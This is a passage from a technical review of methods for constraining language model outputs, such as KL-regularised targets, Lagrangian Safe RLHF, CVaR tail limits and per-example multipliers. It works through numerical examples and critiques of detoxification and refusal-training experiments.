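$$D_{KL}(p_\theta \,\|\, q) = \ln R(x, y_{<i}) - \sum_{y_i} p_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}) \ln R(x, y_{\le i})$$

For the prompt "My neighbour is", $R$ is 0.7 before the next token, 0.9 after "always" and 0.4 after "such". The loss at this step is $\ln 0.7 - (0.6 \ln 0.9 + 0.4 \ln 0.4) \approx 0.073$ nats.

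The penalty is zero whenever all possible next tokens lead to the same $R$. It is nearly zero in harmless text, where $R$ stays close to 1. It is also zero in the middle of a rant if 95% of the continuations will fail whichever word comes next. The penalty depends on differences in risk between tokens rather than the overall level of risk, so it is concentrated on the tokens that determine whether the text fails.

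Along the model's own outputs, most of the terms cancel, because the $\ln R$ after one token is the $\ln R$ before the next. The expected total therefore depends only on $R$ at the prompt and on the estimates for finished outputs. Suppose the auxiliary model gives failing outputs a 1% chance of passing and is otherwise accurate. The total for this prompt is then about 1.03 nats, of which the choice between "always" and "such" contributes only 0.07 and later words contribute the rest. The sum equals the divergence between whole outputs only if the text is sampled from the model itself. In text from elsewhere, prefixes occur with different frequencies, so the sum only approximates that divergence.

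The cross-entropy term pulls the model towards the training text and away from $q$. If that text consists of samples from the model, "such" follows the prompt 40% of the time, while $q$ gives it a probability of 22.9%. The total loss for this word is smallest when "such" has a probability of 31.0% at $\lambda = 1$, 25.6% at $\lambda = 5$ and 23.7% at $\lambda = 20$. Meng and colleagues likewise write that training converges somewhere between the model and $q$.

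### Why repeated rounds help

$R$ is the chance that an output passes if the current model finishes it, so old estimates become outdated as the model trains. For example, 40% of the continuations of "such" might pass before a round of training and 80% after it. An auxiliary model that still estimates 0.4 would then penalise the word too heavily, and new samples correct that estimate.

The correction that $q$ applies also gets smaller as the model approaches the constraint. When $R$ is at least 0.95 after every token, the token rule can change the relative probability of two tokens by at most about 5%. Errors in estimates that stay within that range therefore have little effect. This fits the claim by Meng and colleagues that their estimate of the target becomes more accurate with each round, but they support the claim with the toxicity of the final model and didn't measure the accuracy of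 the estimates directly.

Repeating the procedure can suppress a harmless word more than the constraint requires if early words adapt faster than later ones, a side effect the paper doesn't discuss. This can happen because each new target is the closest compliant distribution to the current model, which is no longer the original one. Suppose that after one round the probability of "such" has fallen to 25.6% but the later words haven't changed, so that $R$ is still 0.4 after "such" and 0.9 after the other word. The next target gives "such" only 13.3%, well below the 22.9% it had in the original target. If the later words had improved enough for every output to pass, the new target would leave "such" at 25.6%. Only the cross-entropy term limits this drift, and only if its text resembles what the original model would write.

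### Running the steps at the same time

In the sequential version, sampling and labelling, training the auxiliary model, and training the language model wait for one another. The parallel version runs all three at once, each with the results of the round before. In round 4, for example:

- the model from round 3 writes new samples;
- the auxiliary model trains on the samples collected in round 3, which the model from round 2 wrote;
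- the language model trains against the auxiliary model from round 3, which learned from samples that the model from round 1 wrote.

The estimates are therefore two rounds out of date when the language model uses them. Whether this matters depends on how much the model changes per round.

Meng and colleagues report a threefold speed-up, which follows from choosing settings that make the three steps take about equally long, but they give no running times. In their diagram, the first round's steps still run one after another, so five rounds would take 7 units of time instead of 15, which is 2.1 times faster. The speed-up approaches threefold as the number of rounds grows. Total computation doesn't fall, because the same work is spread across more hardware. They count only the penalty and the saving of checkpoints as extra time over ordinary fine-tuning.

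### Weighting stored text

Sampling from a large model is slow, so Meng and colleagues also describe a way to train the auxiliary model on existing text. They multiply the loss for each text by the probability that the current model would generate it, and they assume that no text occurs twice.

These weights differ enormously. Two 32-token texts with perplexities of 10 and 20 under the model have probabilities of $10^{-32}$ and $20^{-32}$, so the first gets $2^{32}$, or about 4.3 billion, times as much weight as the second. In a large collection, a few predictable texts would determine nearly everything the auxiliary model learns. Short texts also get more weight, because each extra token multiplies the probability by a number below 1.

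The weights are also incomplete because they leave out the probability that each text entered the collection. Importance sampling, the standard way to learn about one distribution from samples of another, divides the model's probability of a text by that probability, as Meng and colleagues did in 2022 when they sampled from an altered model. Without the division, removing duplicates gives the right average only if every possible text was equally likely to be collected, which is not true of any real corpus.

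The 2024 detoxification experiments avoided the problem by using plain random samples from the language model, so they provide no evidence about whether the weighting works.

### When violations are rare

Sampling has its own weakness in that it yields fewer toxic examples as training succeeds. A set of 10,000 samples contains about 100 toxic examples if 1% of outputs are toxic, but only about one if 0.01% are. An insult that never appears in the samples will probably get an estimate close to that of an ordinary word, so the penalty will barely affect it.

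The effect is the opposite for constraints that outputs rarely satisfy. In *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024) trained models to include a required string or to give a sad story a happy ending. Their method trains only on outputs that pass, so useful examples become more frequent as the model improves. In detoxification, most outputs pass from the start, and failures become scarce as the model improves.

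In *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) demonstrated the problem for reinforcement learning, which depends on samples in the same way. They trained the small model DistilGPT2 on a single prompt, "This man is a", with outputs of at most two tokens. With outputs this short, they could calculate the total probability of a list of bad words, mostly swear words, without sampling. Two standard algorithms reduced this probability quickly at first and then hardly any further.

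Zhao and colleagues' own method, RePULSe, trains a second model to produce low-reward outputs and then lowers the probability of those outputs in the first model. As the first model improves, the second keeps searching for the bad outputs that remain. The probability of bad words kept falling and ended much lower, with nearly the same average reward. RePULSe needs two sets of samples per update, so they gave it half as many updates as the other methods to keep the comparison fair.

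A similar idea should work for the auxiliary model, although Meng and colleagues don't try it in either paper. In 2022 they had too few passing outputs, so they used a half-trained auxiliary model to steer sampling towards them, then reweighted the samples to keep the expected loss the same. The same correction applies when sampling is steered towards failures. If a steered model writes a certain toxic reply 20 times as often as the original, each copy gets a weight of 1/20. The auxiliary model would have many more failures to learn from, without learning to overestimate how common they are.

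### The repairs in DiNADO

In *DiNADO*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) traced several faults of the auxiliary model to its design. One is that the gradient is noisy when an outcome is rare. If 1% of outputs pass and the model estimates that rate exactly, 99 samples in 100 push the estimate down slightly, and the remaining one pushes it up about a hundred times as hard. These gradients average to zero, but their variance is 101, compared with 4 when half the outputs pass. The variance is also 101 when 1% of outputs fail.

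This calculation probably overstates the problem. It measures the gradient with respect to the estimated probability, but most classifiers compute that probability with a sigmoid, and the gradient with respect to the sigmoid's input never exceeds 1. Rare outcomes are still hard to learn, because only a few samples contain information about them.

Another fault is that the scale of the estimates is ambiguous. Halving all of them leaves $q$ unchanged, since renormalising removes any common factor. This is harmless in the main training, where the labels fix the scale. But Lu and colleagues found that the method often needs a warm-up, in which the combined model first imitates examples that pass. During the warm-up, infinitely many settings of the auxiliary model fit equally well. DiNADO therefore splits the estimate into a relative score for each candidate token and a separate scale factor,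 and the warm-up affects only the relative scores. There are three versions:

- DiNADO-Hard calculates the scale factor from the consistency condition, which then holds exactly.
- DiNADO-Soft predicts the scale factor at each step and keeps the consistency penalty.
- DiNADO-Merge has no separate network for the relative scores. It fine-tunes the language model itself and reads the scores off the ratio between the new and the old token probabilities.

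The results below are from the CommonGen development set, with GPT-2 Large as the language model. BLEU measures word overlap with reference sentences, and coverage is the share of required words that appear.

| Method | BLEU | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Original NADO | 30.8 | 97.6% |
| DiNADO-Hard | 28.9 | 97.7% |
| DiNADO-Soft | 31.6 | 98.6% |
| DiNADO-Merge, without reranking | 32.3 | 98.4% |

Requiring exact consistency hurt DiNADO-Hard, because if its initial estimate for the prompt is too high, the requirement can force later estimates above 1, which is impossible for a probability. DiNADO-Merge did best on BLEU, and like the 2024 method of Meng and colleagues, it leaves a single model that runs at normal speed. Unlike that method, it trains the new model by fitting its probability ratios to the oracle's labels, so it needs neither a frozen $q$ nor a penalty weight to balance against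 imitation.

Lu and colleagues also reduced the number of samples needed per prompt by keeping only distinct outputs and weighting them by their normalised probability under the language model. With four samples per prompt, DiNADO-Soft reached a coverage of 96.7%, while the original method reached 87.4% with four and 97.6% with 32. DiNADO-Soft's BLEU score was 28.6 with four samples and 30.6 with eight, close to the original method's 30.8 with 32.

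It is unclear how much of this would carry over to detoxification. Lu and colleagues tested DiNADO on required words and on formal translation, where a few likely sentences can account for much of the probability. Open-ended continuations of 32 tokens are far more varied, so four of them cover almost none of the possibilities, and weighting by probability would again give most of the weight to the most predictable one.

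### The first detoxification experiment

Meng and colleagues first tested their method on Llama-7B, training on 50,000 prompts from each of RealToxicityPrompts and ToxiGen and testing on 5,000 more from each. The auxiliary model had 8 layers, and $\lambda$ was 5. They divided the training prompts into five groups and ran five rounds.

They compared it with reinforcement learning, with the classifier's score as the reward, and with decoding control, which leaves Llama's weights unchanged and uses the auxiliary model to adjust the token probabilities during generation.

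| Method | Average Perspective score | Toxic outputs on ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated Llama-7B | 0.315 | 23.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.269 | 12.3% |
| Decoding control | 0.289 | 14.4% |
| Fine-tuning, sequential | 0.259 | 11.0% |
| Fine-tuning, parallel | 0.261 | 10.9% |

Both versions of the new method outperformed the other methods on both datasets. The parallel version did about as well as the sequential one, so the outdated estimates apparently caused little harm here. The new method also beat reinforcement learning on the Perspective score, even though reinforcement learning trained on that score directly and the new method only had labels for whether the score exceeded 0.1.

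The margins over reinforcement learning are small, though. On ToxiGen the margin is 1.3 to 1.4 percentage points. With one output for each of 5,000 prompts, the difference between two such rates has a standard error of about 0.64 points if the two sets of outputs are independent, so the margin is about two standard errors. This standard error excludes variation between training runs, which can be considerable in reinforcement learning. Meng and colleagues report a single figure per method, with no repeated runs or error bars. The advantage over decoding control is larger and more convincing.

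They attribute that advantage to the repeated rounds. This makes some sense, because decoding control samples directly from the first estimate of $q$, while one round of fine-tuning moves the model only part of the way there. Outperforming decoding control therefore suggests that the later rounds contributed. But the two methods also differ in other ways, and a version fine-tuned for a single round would have been a cleaner test. The comparison also lacks a version fine-tuned on the same text without the penalty.

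The paper also leaves unclear which prompts the rival methods were trained on. It says that both drew 32 samples for each prompt in the evaluation set, but also that all methods had the same amount of training data. If the first statement is literally true, the rival methods would have benefited from training on the test prompts, but having only a tenth as many prompts would have hurt them.

The comparison omits preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse outputs. Meng and colleagues argue that a classifier already defines the goal and that using its score as a reward is "much more effective" than comparing pairs, but they offer no experiment to support this. The omission is a serious gap because preference methods were already popular in 2024 and a classifier can easily produce the pairs.

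### Why some outputs are still toxic

With $\delta = 1$, no output should fail, but about 11% of the ToxiGen outputs did. The paper doesn't report a failure rate for RealToxicityPrompts, but at least 18% of those outputs must have failed the oracle used in training, because their average score was 0.261. A passing output scores at most 0.1 and a failing one at most 1.

The model falls short of the constraint mainly because the loss trades the constraint off against cross-entropy. A fixed penalty stops changing the model once its gradient balances that of the cross-entropy term, whether or not the constraint holds. Imperfect estimates of $R$, the limit of five rounds and the change from training prompts to new ones may also contribute to the shortfall, but the experiment doesn't separate these causes.

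Even ideal training would leave some risk, since no token's probability is ever exactly zero. Kim and colleagues prove a more general limit. They consider a model that writes a hard puzzle followed by a guess at its solution, and an oracle that accepts only correct solutions. The target distribution at $\delta = 1$ contains only solvable puzzles, so the token probabilities of a model that matched it would show whether a puzzle has a solution. Under the standard assumption that P ≠ NP, no language model can do this quickly for every puzzle. Toxicity is unlikely to be as hard as this, but the result rules out a general guarantee that training can reach $q^*$.

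Kim and colleagues therefore combine fine-tuning with rejection sampling, which generates outputs until one passes the oracle. They show that the divergence of $q^*$ from the fine-tuned model equals the distortion that remains after rejection plus the negative logarithm of the pass rate, so training that reduces this divergence limits both the distortion and the number of attempts.

Rejection sampling would also have been a useful baseline in the Llama experiment. Before fine-tuning, the model passed the ToxiGen classifier 77% of the time. If that rate were the same for every prompt, rejection sampling would need only 1.3 attempts on average to produce an exact sample from $q^*$. After parallel fine-tuning, the average would be 1.12 attempts. However, the classifier would have to run on every reply, and prompts that nearly always lead to toxic text would need many more attempts. Fine-tuning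 could help most on those prompts, but averages over a whole test set don't show how well it works there.

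## Constraints on the average, on each prompt and on the worst cases

A model can have a low average failure rate and still fail often on a few prompts. Suppose a test set has 1,000 prompts. The model violates the constraint 0.2% of the time on 950 of them and 40% of the time on the other 50. The average violation rate is 2.19%, and eliminating every violation on the 950 easy prompts would lower it only to 2.0%.

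### Four ways to state the limit

Let $v(x)$ be the probability that the model's output to prompt $x$ fails the oracle, and let $\epsilon = 1 - \delta$ be the permitted rate. A developer can make any of these demands:

- A limit on the average requires $\mathbb{E}_x[v(x)] \le \epsilon$.
- A limit for each prompt requires $v(x) \le \epsilon$ for every $x$. Meng and colleagues stated their constraint in this form.
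- A limit on the tail requires that the mean of $v(x)$ over the worst few per cent of prompts is at most $\epsilon$. The name for this mean is conditional value at risk (CVaR).
- A ban on violations requires $C(x,y) = 1$ for every output the model can produce.

The tail limit lies between the first two limits. It becomes the limit on the average if the "worst few per cent" is expanded to the whole test set, and the limit for each prompt if it is narrowed to a single prompt. The table shows how two improvements to the imaginary model would affect the quantity that each limit applies to.

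| Quantity | At first | 950 easy prompts perfected | Failures halved on 50 hard prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average violation rate | 2.19% | 2.00% | 1.19% |
| Mean rate on the worst 10% of prompts | 20.1% | 20.0% | 10.1% |
| Highest rate on any prompt | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Prompts with any risk of violation | 1,000 | 50 | 1,000 |

If a developer sets $\epsilon$ at 2.5% for the average, the model here already satisfies the constraint. Applying the same limit to each prompt would require a sixteenfold reduction on the hard prompts.

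Limits on each prompt are also much harder to verify than a limit on the average. To be 95% confident that one prompt's violation rate is below 1%, a tester needs 299 outputs with no violations, or 299,000 outputs for all 1,000 prompts. For the average, 299 outputs from randomly drawn prompts are enough if none of them is a violation. A prompt with a 5% violation rate has a 28% chance of showing no violations in the customary 25 samples.

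Most training methods limit only the average cost. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025) first states its problem as a ban on violations, then replaces the ban with a limit on the expected cost, because a ban covers every possible response and is hard to enforce with a neural network.

### Safe RLHF and its multiplier

The model for this work is Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023. As Du and colleagues describe it, the method learns two scoring models from separate human comparisons: a reward $r(x,y)$ for helpfulness and a cost $c(x,y)$ for harmfulness. It then looks for the model $\pi$ that solves

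$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] \le 0$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this stage of training and $\beta$ is a fixed weight. The Lagrangian moves the constraint into the objective with a multiplier $\mu \ge 0$:

$$L(\pi, \mu) = \mathbb{E}[r(x,y) - \mu\, c(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

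Training alternates between two updates. Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights to raise $L$, with $r - \mu c$ as the reward. The multiplier then moves in proportion to the violation:

$$\mu \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\ \mu + \eta\, \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)]\bigr)$$

With a step size $\eta$ of 0.1, an average cost of 0.3 raises $\mu$ from 1.00 to 1.03, and an average cost of −0.2 lowers it from 1.00 to 0.98. The fixed penalty weight of Meng and colleagues can be too small to make the model comply, but $\mu$ keeps growing as long as the average cost is over the limit.

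The cost can be negative, which makes a constraint on the average even weaker. Nine very harmless replies with a cost of −1 cancel one reply with a cost of 9. *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) makes this objection to Safe RLHF. The problem is smaller with a 0-or-1 oracle, because no output can score better than acceptable, but a low rate of violations on easy prompts can still offset a high rate on hard ones.

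Later methods keep the framework and tighten the constraint. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) mentions two. HC-RLHF replaces the limit on expected cost with a high-confidence guarantee, and RAD compares whole distributions of cost instead of their averages.

### Distributions and network weights

If $\pi$ can be any distribution over outputs, the constrained problem has a concave objective and a linear constraint, so there are no inferior local optima in which training could get stuck. To see why, suppose a coin flip decides which of two models answers. The expected reward and expected cost of this mixture are exactly the averages of the two models' values, and its KL divergence from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is at most the average of theirs.

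Chittepu and colleagues add the condition that some distribution has an expected cost strictly below the limit. Solving the constrained problem is then equivalent to finding the right multiplier $\mu$. For any $\mu$, the best distribution is $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ reweighted by $e^{(r - \mu c)/\beta}$, the same exponential form as $q^*$. Its expected cost never rises as $\mu$ grows, so a binary search finds the right value. They use this search to set $\mu$ for a model with frozen weights.

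The extra condition fails for a complete ban with a 0-or-1 oracle, because no distribution can have a violation rate below zero. The multiplier would then have to be infinite, like the exponent in $q^*$ at $\delta = 1$.

Network weights break the argument in a different place. Averaging the weights of two networks doesn't average their output distributions, so a network may be unable to reproduce the mixture. Take an imaginary case in which training can reach only three models and the limit is a 5% violation rate. The last three columns of the table give each model's reward after a penalty, with $\mu$ charged per percentage point of violations:

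| Model | Reward | Violation rate | $\mu = 0.5$ | $\mu = 0.7$ | Squared penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10% | **5.0** | 3.0 | −2.5 |
| B | 5 | 4% | 3.0 | 2.2 | **5.0** |
| C | 4 | 0% | 4.0 | **4.0** | 4.0 |

B is the best model that complies, but no value of $\mu$ selects it. Model A scores highest when $\mu$ is below 0.6, and model C does when it is above 0.6. The multiplier would rise whenever training arrived at A and fall whenever it arrived at C, so it would never settle. A coin flip between A and C would have a reward of 7 and a violation rate of exactly 5%. This mixture is the solution that the theory gives for distributions, but it isn't one of the three networks. A very flexible network might come close to the mixture, so the gap may be small in practice, but it is no longer guaranteed to be zero.

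The last column subtracts 0.5 times the square of the excess over 5 percentage points, which selects B. The penalty grows quickly with large violations and is zero once a model complies, so it no longer favours C over B. An augmented Lagrangian combines such a squared term with a multiplier and restores the guarantee for many non-concave problems.

### Oscillation during training

Even when the right multiplier exists, alternating updates can circle around it. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) illustrates this with a problem whose solution is zero for both variables. In its simplest version, each step adds $0.1m$ to a number $x$ and subtracts $0.1x$ from a number $m$, using the old values of both. The pair spirals outward, and its distance from zero grows by about 0.5% per step, or twelvefold after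 500 steps.

Standard guarantees cover the average over all the steps, but developers deploy the model from the last step. The toy problem exaggerates the danger because it has no KL penalty, which can damp the circling if the steps are small enough. Li and colleagues point out that even with the penalty, the multiplier enters the Lagrangian linearly, so the usual proofs that the last step converges do not apply.

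Their remedy is an optimistic update. The algorithm first predicts where the model and the multiplier will be after the next step. It then steps from the old position, updating each variable using the predicted value of the other. In the toy problem, the distance then shrinks by about 0.5% per step instead of growing. They prove that the last iterate converges to the optimum when optimising over all distributions. For a real network, they prove convergence only to a neighbourhood of the optimum, whose size depends on estimation errors and on how well the network can represent the ideal distribution.

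Another way to avoid the circling is to train the model to near its optimum for the current multiplier before changing the multiplier. Du and colleagues do this with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. One model learns from the helpfulness comparisons, and a second learns from the harmfulness comparisons in a loss that includes the first model and the multiplier. The method trains two models instead of the three in Safe RLHF, and it has bounds on the lost reward and the remaining violation. Li and colleagues object that this general kind of nested training takes a lot of compute, because the inner problem has to be solved again for every new multiplier.

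All of these remedies make the model meet its limit more reliably, but the limit still applies to an average.

### One multiplier for unequal prompts

Like a fixed penalty weight, a single multiplier changes the odds of passing by the same factor on every prompt, so hard prompts still end up with lower pass rates than easy ones. In the example of the 1,000 prompts, the closest distribution that meets a limit of 1% on the average multiplies the odds of passing by about 2.9 throughout:

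| Factor on the odds of passing | 950 easy prompts | 50 hard prompts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (original model) | 0.2% | 40% | 2.19% |
| 2.9 | 0.07% | 18.7% | 1.0% |
| 66 | 0.003% | 1.0% | 0.05% |

The model then meets its limit while still failing nearly one time in five on the hard prompts. Reducing the failure rate on each hard prompt to 1% requires a factor of 66 and raises the minimum KL divergence on a hard prompt from 0.10 to 0.46 nats.

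In theory, a developer could apply the factor of 66 to every prompt and do little damage. The easy prompts already pass 99.8% of the time, so no factor can move them more than 0.002 nats. Prompts of intermediate difficulty would change more than necessary, and so would harmless prompts that the oracle misjudges, but there is no other strong mathematical reason against a large common weight.

The evidence against it comes from training actual networks, where all prompts share the same weights. Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, trained a small model to rank text passages. The constraint required the relevant passage to score higher than nine irrelevant ones by a set margin, and the objective was to place short passages near the top. With a limit on the average, the typical example cleared the margin by 59 points while the worst 5% missed it by 112. Large margins on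 easy examples offset the failures on hard ones, much as in the imaginary test set. With other settings of the average limit, the worst 5% missed the margin by between 112 and 145 points.

A large fixed penalty did better than that. Raising its weight a hundredfold reduced the tail violation from 224 points to 21. But the tail violation was only 1.5 points when each example had its own multiplier, and that model also ranked relevant passages higher. The paper states that larger penalties leave the tail largely unchanged, but its full results don't support this at the highest setting.

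### Training on the worst outputs

An earlier approach trains directly on the tail. Chaudhary and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 and GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, by reinforcement learning that eventually uses only the outputs with the lowest rewards in each batch, instead of all of them as in ordinary training. They tested toxicity with prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and from Jigsaw, a dataset of online comments, and added a task of finishing film reviews positively.

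They introduce the focus on the worst outputs gradually, because a model trained only on those from the start gets few examples of success. The model first goes through supervised fine-tuning on non-toxic text, then learns from whole batches. After that, the share of outputs the algorithm keeps falls at a constant rate until it reaches the chosen risk level.

The risk-averse model earned higher rewards than ordinary RLHF, particularly on the most toxic prompts. However, the reward model for the film review task has a weakness, because it scores only sentiment. In one printed example, a review that has just called a film awful and its plot stupid goes on to call the acting fantastic, and this reversal raises its score. The method also improves the worst cases without limiting how bad they can be, and the developer can't specify a violation rate in advance.

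The tail here consists of outputs pooled over many prompts. If each output is scored only as pass or fail, the failure rate among the worst 5% of outputs is 20 times the average whenever the average is below 5%, so limiting one is the same as limiting the other. In the example, 2.19% of all outputs fail, so the failure rate in the tail is 2.19/5, or 43.8%. Tail methods therefore need graded scores, which distinguish a mild insult from a vicious one, or a tail measured over prompts.

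In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) define the tail separately for each prompt, as the worst share $\alpha$ of the responses to it, and then average over prompts. Selecting the worst responses by sorting is noisy, since 20 samples contain only one from the worst 5%. They avoid sorting by using another expression for the CVaR of a reward $Z$:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \max_\eta \left\{ \eta - \frac{1}{\alpha}\, \mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(\eta - Z,\, 0)\bigr] \right\}$$

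The best $\eta$ is the reward that separates the worst fraction $\alpha$ of responses from the rest, and only responses with rewards below $\eta$ are penalized. A small network learns to predict this threshold from the prompt and $\alpha$, while the language model is trained to increase the whole expression.

A pass-or-fail score would also be a problem here because, at $\alpha = 0.05$, the worst 5% of responses to a hard prompt are all failures whether its violation rate is 40% or 10%. Reducing the rate from 40% to 10% would therefore not improve the score for those worst responses. Graded rewards mostly avoid this problem.

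Users can choose $\alpha$ after training, which is the main novelty. A medical service, for example, could choose a smaller $\alpha$ than a creative-writing tool. The model has several sets of weight adjustments, and a small gating network mixes them according to the chosen risk level. In tests on models from 70 million to 8 billion parameters, Liu and colleagues found that the single model performed about as well as separate models each trained for one risk level. Adjusting the weights also controlled risk more reliably than stating the risk level in the prompt.

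### One multiplier for each training example

Hounie and colleagues went further and gave every training example its own limit and its own multiplier. Let $v_i$ be the amount by which example $i$ exceeds its limit, negative if it complies. Their augmented Lagrangian adds this term to the example's ordinary loss:

$$a \max\left(0,\ v_i + \frac{\mu_i}{2a}\right)^2 - \frac{\mu_i^2}{4a}$$

While $\mu_i$ is zero, this is a squared penalty $a v_i^2$ on violations. If the example keeps violating its limit, $\mu_i$ grows, and the penalty begins before the limit instead of at it. If the example stays well within its limit, $\mu_i$ shrinks towards zero. The algorithm updates a multiplier only when its example appears in the current batch, and it reuses the loss already computed for training. The only extra storage is one number per example, and training on the ranking task took no longer than with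 an average limit.

Their safety experiment tested refusal and harmfulness, not toxicity, in a small model, Llama-7B. The training data paired about 12,000 unsafe requests with standard refusals. The probability of the refusal had to be above one threshold for each unsafe request and below another for each ordinary instruction. Within these limits, training aimed to keep the model as close as possible to its original behaviour on ordinary instructions. These constraints need no oracle and no sampling, because the model's probability for a fixed text is easy to compute and has a gradient. A constraint on the toxicity of whatever the model writes needs both an oracle and sampling.

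On the worst 5% of test examples, the average violation was 0.09 with individual multipliers, 0.31 with an average limit and 0.32 with a fixed penalty. Violations are measured in log-probability per token, so 0.09 doesn't mean that 9% of outputs were harmful. Three other measures describe the model's behaviour. A response to an unsafe request counts as a refusal if it opens with a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry". The win rate is how often GPT-5.1, as judge, preferred the model's answers over the untreated model's on ordinary instructions. A separate classifier counted harmless responses to another set of prompts.

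| Method | Refusals | Win rate | Harmless responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated model | 0.0% | 50.0% | 29.9% |
| Safe-DPO, highest refusal rate | 74.7% | 15.7% | 78.6% |
| Average limit, highest refusal rate | 100.0% | 41.2% | 96.4% |
| Average limit, next highest | 70.0% | 44.2% | 88.0% |
| Limit for each example | 99.8% | 45.0% | 96.6% |

Near-complete refusal thus lowered the win rate by 5.0 percentage points with individual limits and 8.8 with an average limit. The paper reports these as losses of 5% and 9%, but they are 10% and 18% of the starting 50% rate. It also reports the larger loss for the baseline methods in general, although Safe-DPO, a preference method adapted for safety, never came close to full refusal.

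The 3.8-point difference in win rate is modest, and the paper gives no error bars for the win rates. It does give a spread for the share of harmless responses, which was 96 ± 2% with individual limits and 78 ± 30% with the strictest average limit. If that spread reflects repeated runs, the new method's stability may matter more than its advantage in win rate.

The guarantee also covers only the training examples, since a new prompt has no multiplier. Hounie and colleagues report that when they trained Llama-7B on a different safety dataset, the constraint values improved on the training examples but hardly changed on the test examples. They then switched datasets.

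### Label errors and relaxed limits

Strict limits for each example make training sensitive to wrong labels. If an annotator has marked "How do I kill a Python process?" as unsafe, the model can still answer it helpfully and meet an average limit, but under an individual limit the multiplier for that example will grow until the model refuses. The model may then refuse other questions about programming too.

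Hounie and colleagues respond by letting example $i$ exceed its limit by an amount $u_i$, with a penalty of $b u_i^2$ added to the objective. The developer chooses $b$. The penalty introduces a term that shrinks the multipliers, so the multiplier of an example that can't meet its limit can't grow indefinitely. Although the paper calls the relaxation learned, the relaxed problem is the same as ordinary training with a fixed squared penalty of weight $b$ on each example's excess over its limit, because the smallest permitted $u_i$ is always exactly that excess.

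Such a penalty gives way wherever compliance is expensive, whatever the reason. It can't distinguish a mislabelled question from a correctly labelled one that the model finds difficult, and the difficult ones are why individual limits exist at all. In the safety experiment, relaxation gave up a lot of refusal for a little helpfulness:

| Limit for each example | Refusals | Win rate | Harmless responses |
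|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 99.8% | 45.0% | 96.6% |
| Relaxed, $b = 20$ | 73.0% | 46.8% | 76.6% |
| Relaxed, $b = 10$ | 49.3% | 48.4% | 61.2% |
| Relaxed, $b = 5$ | 21.0% | 49.9% | 45.8% |

The relaxed version did better in a third task, in which a model had to decide whether to call a software tool, ask a question or decline. Its accuracy matched or slightly exceeded that of the strict version (80.0% against 79.5% for one model and 84.1% against 83.7% for another).

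Neither result provides much evidence about label errors. The safety data had been filtered to keep only examples on which more than two annotators agreed unanimously, which probably removed most of the errors before training. A direct test would flip a known share of the labels and compare the strict and relaxed versions.

In detoxification, the labels come from a classifier, whose mistakes tend to fall on the same kinds of text. For the earlier medical prompt, an oracle wrongly rejects the 60% of continuations that name a body part. In the example of the 1,000 prompts, the limit on the average multiplied the odds of passing by 2.9. The same change here would still leave body parts in 34% of continuations. Limiting rejections to 1% for this prompt would multiply the odds by about 150 and remove nearly all mentions of body parts.

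## Training with filtered data, rewards and preference pairs

Developers have also used an oracle's verdicts to train models without a stated constraint, by choosing training text, rewarding good samples and ranking pairs of outputs. Most of these methods train for lower toxicity without specifying a level at which to stop. They also differ in the distribution that perfect training would reach, which explains many of their failures.

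### Clean text and toxic prompts

The simplest method is to remove toxic text and train on the rest. Gehman and colleagues (2020) continued pretraining GPT-2 on the least toxic 2% of a web corpus. In *Exploring the Limits of Domain-Adaptive Training for Detoxifying Large-Scale Language Models*, Wang, Ping and colleagues (2022) instead used text generated by the model itself. They generated 100,000 documents without a prompt, scored them with Perspective, and trained the model on the least toxic half.

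In the ideal case, cross-entropy training on a set of samples recovers the distribution that produced them. For the cleanest half of a model's own documents, that distribution is $q^*$ at $\delta = 1$, with the median score as the oracle's threshold. Sampling also cut off the least likely tokens, which shifts the target slightly. This target is $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, from the original model. The cleanest 2% of a corpus is $\ln 50$, or 3.9 nats, from the whole corpus, which already differs from the model's own distribution.

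The table shows the toxicity rates for a model with 1.3 billion parameters, with 25 continuations per prompt:

| Extra training text | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 90% |
| Non-toxic comments from Jigsaw | 53% | 90% |
| Cleanest 2% of a web corpus | 33% | 79% |
| Cleanest half of the model's own text | 28% | 75% |

The comments that people had labelled as non-toxic didn't help. Wang and colleagues think self-generated text works better because a deployed model continues its own words, so training on its own text removes a mismatch between training and use.

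Even the best of these models produced at least one toxic continuation for 75% of the toxic prompts. A hypothetical corpus shows why. In it, 10% of documents open with an insult, and 80% of those contain another one later. Of the documents that open politely, 5% turn abusive. A filter that judges whole documents removes every document that contains an insult. Ideal training on the rest reduces the risk after a polite opening from 5% to zero. But no remaining document opens with an insult, so the model's behavior after one doesn't affect the loss, and the original 80% risk may persist. The formula for $q^*$ is also undefined for prompts that already fail, because it divides by $R(x)$, which is zero for them.

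A filter that judged only the continuation would keep the 2% of documents in which harmless text follows the insult, so the model could learn from them. The oracle used by Meng and colleagues can judge the continuation alone because it takes the prompt and the output separately. They give a similar reason for avoiding filtering, that toxic prompts are unlike anything in the filtered corpus, and add that filtering makes no active use of the bad examples.

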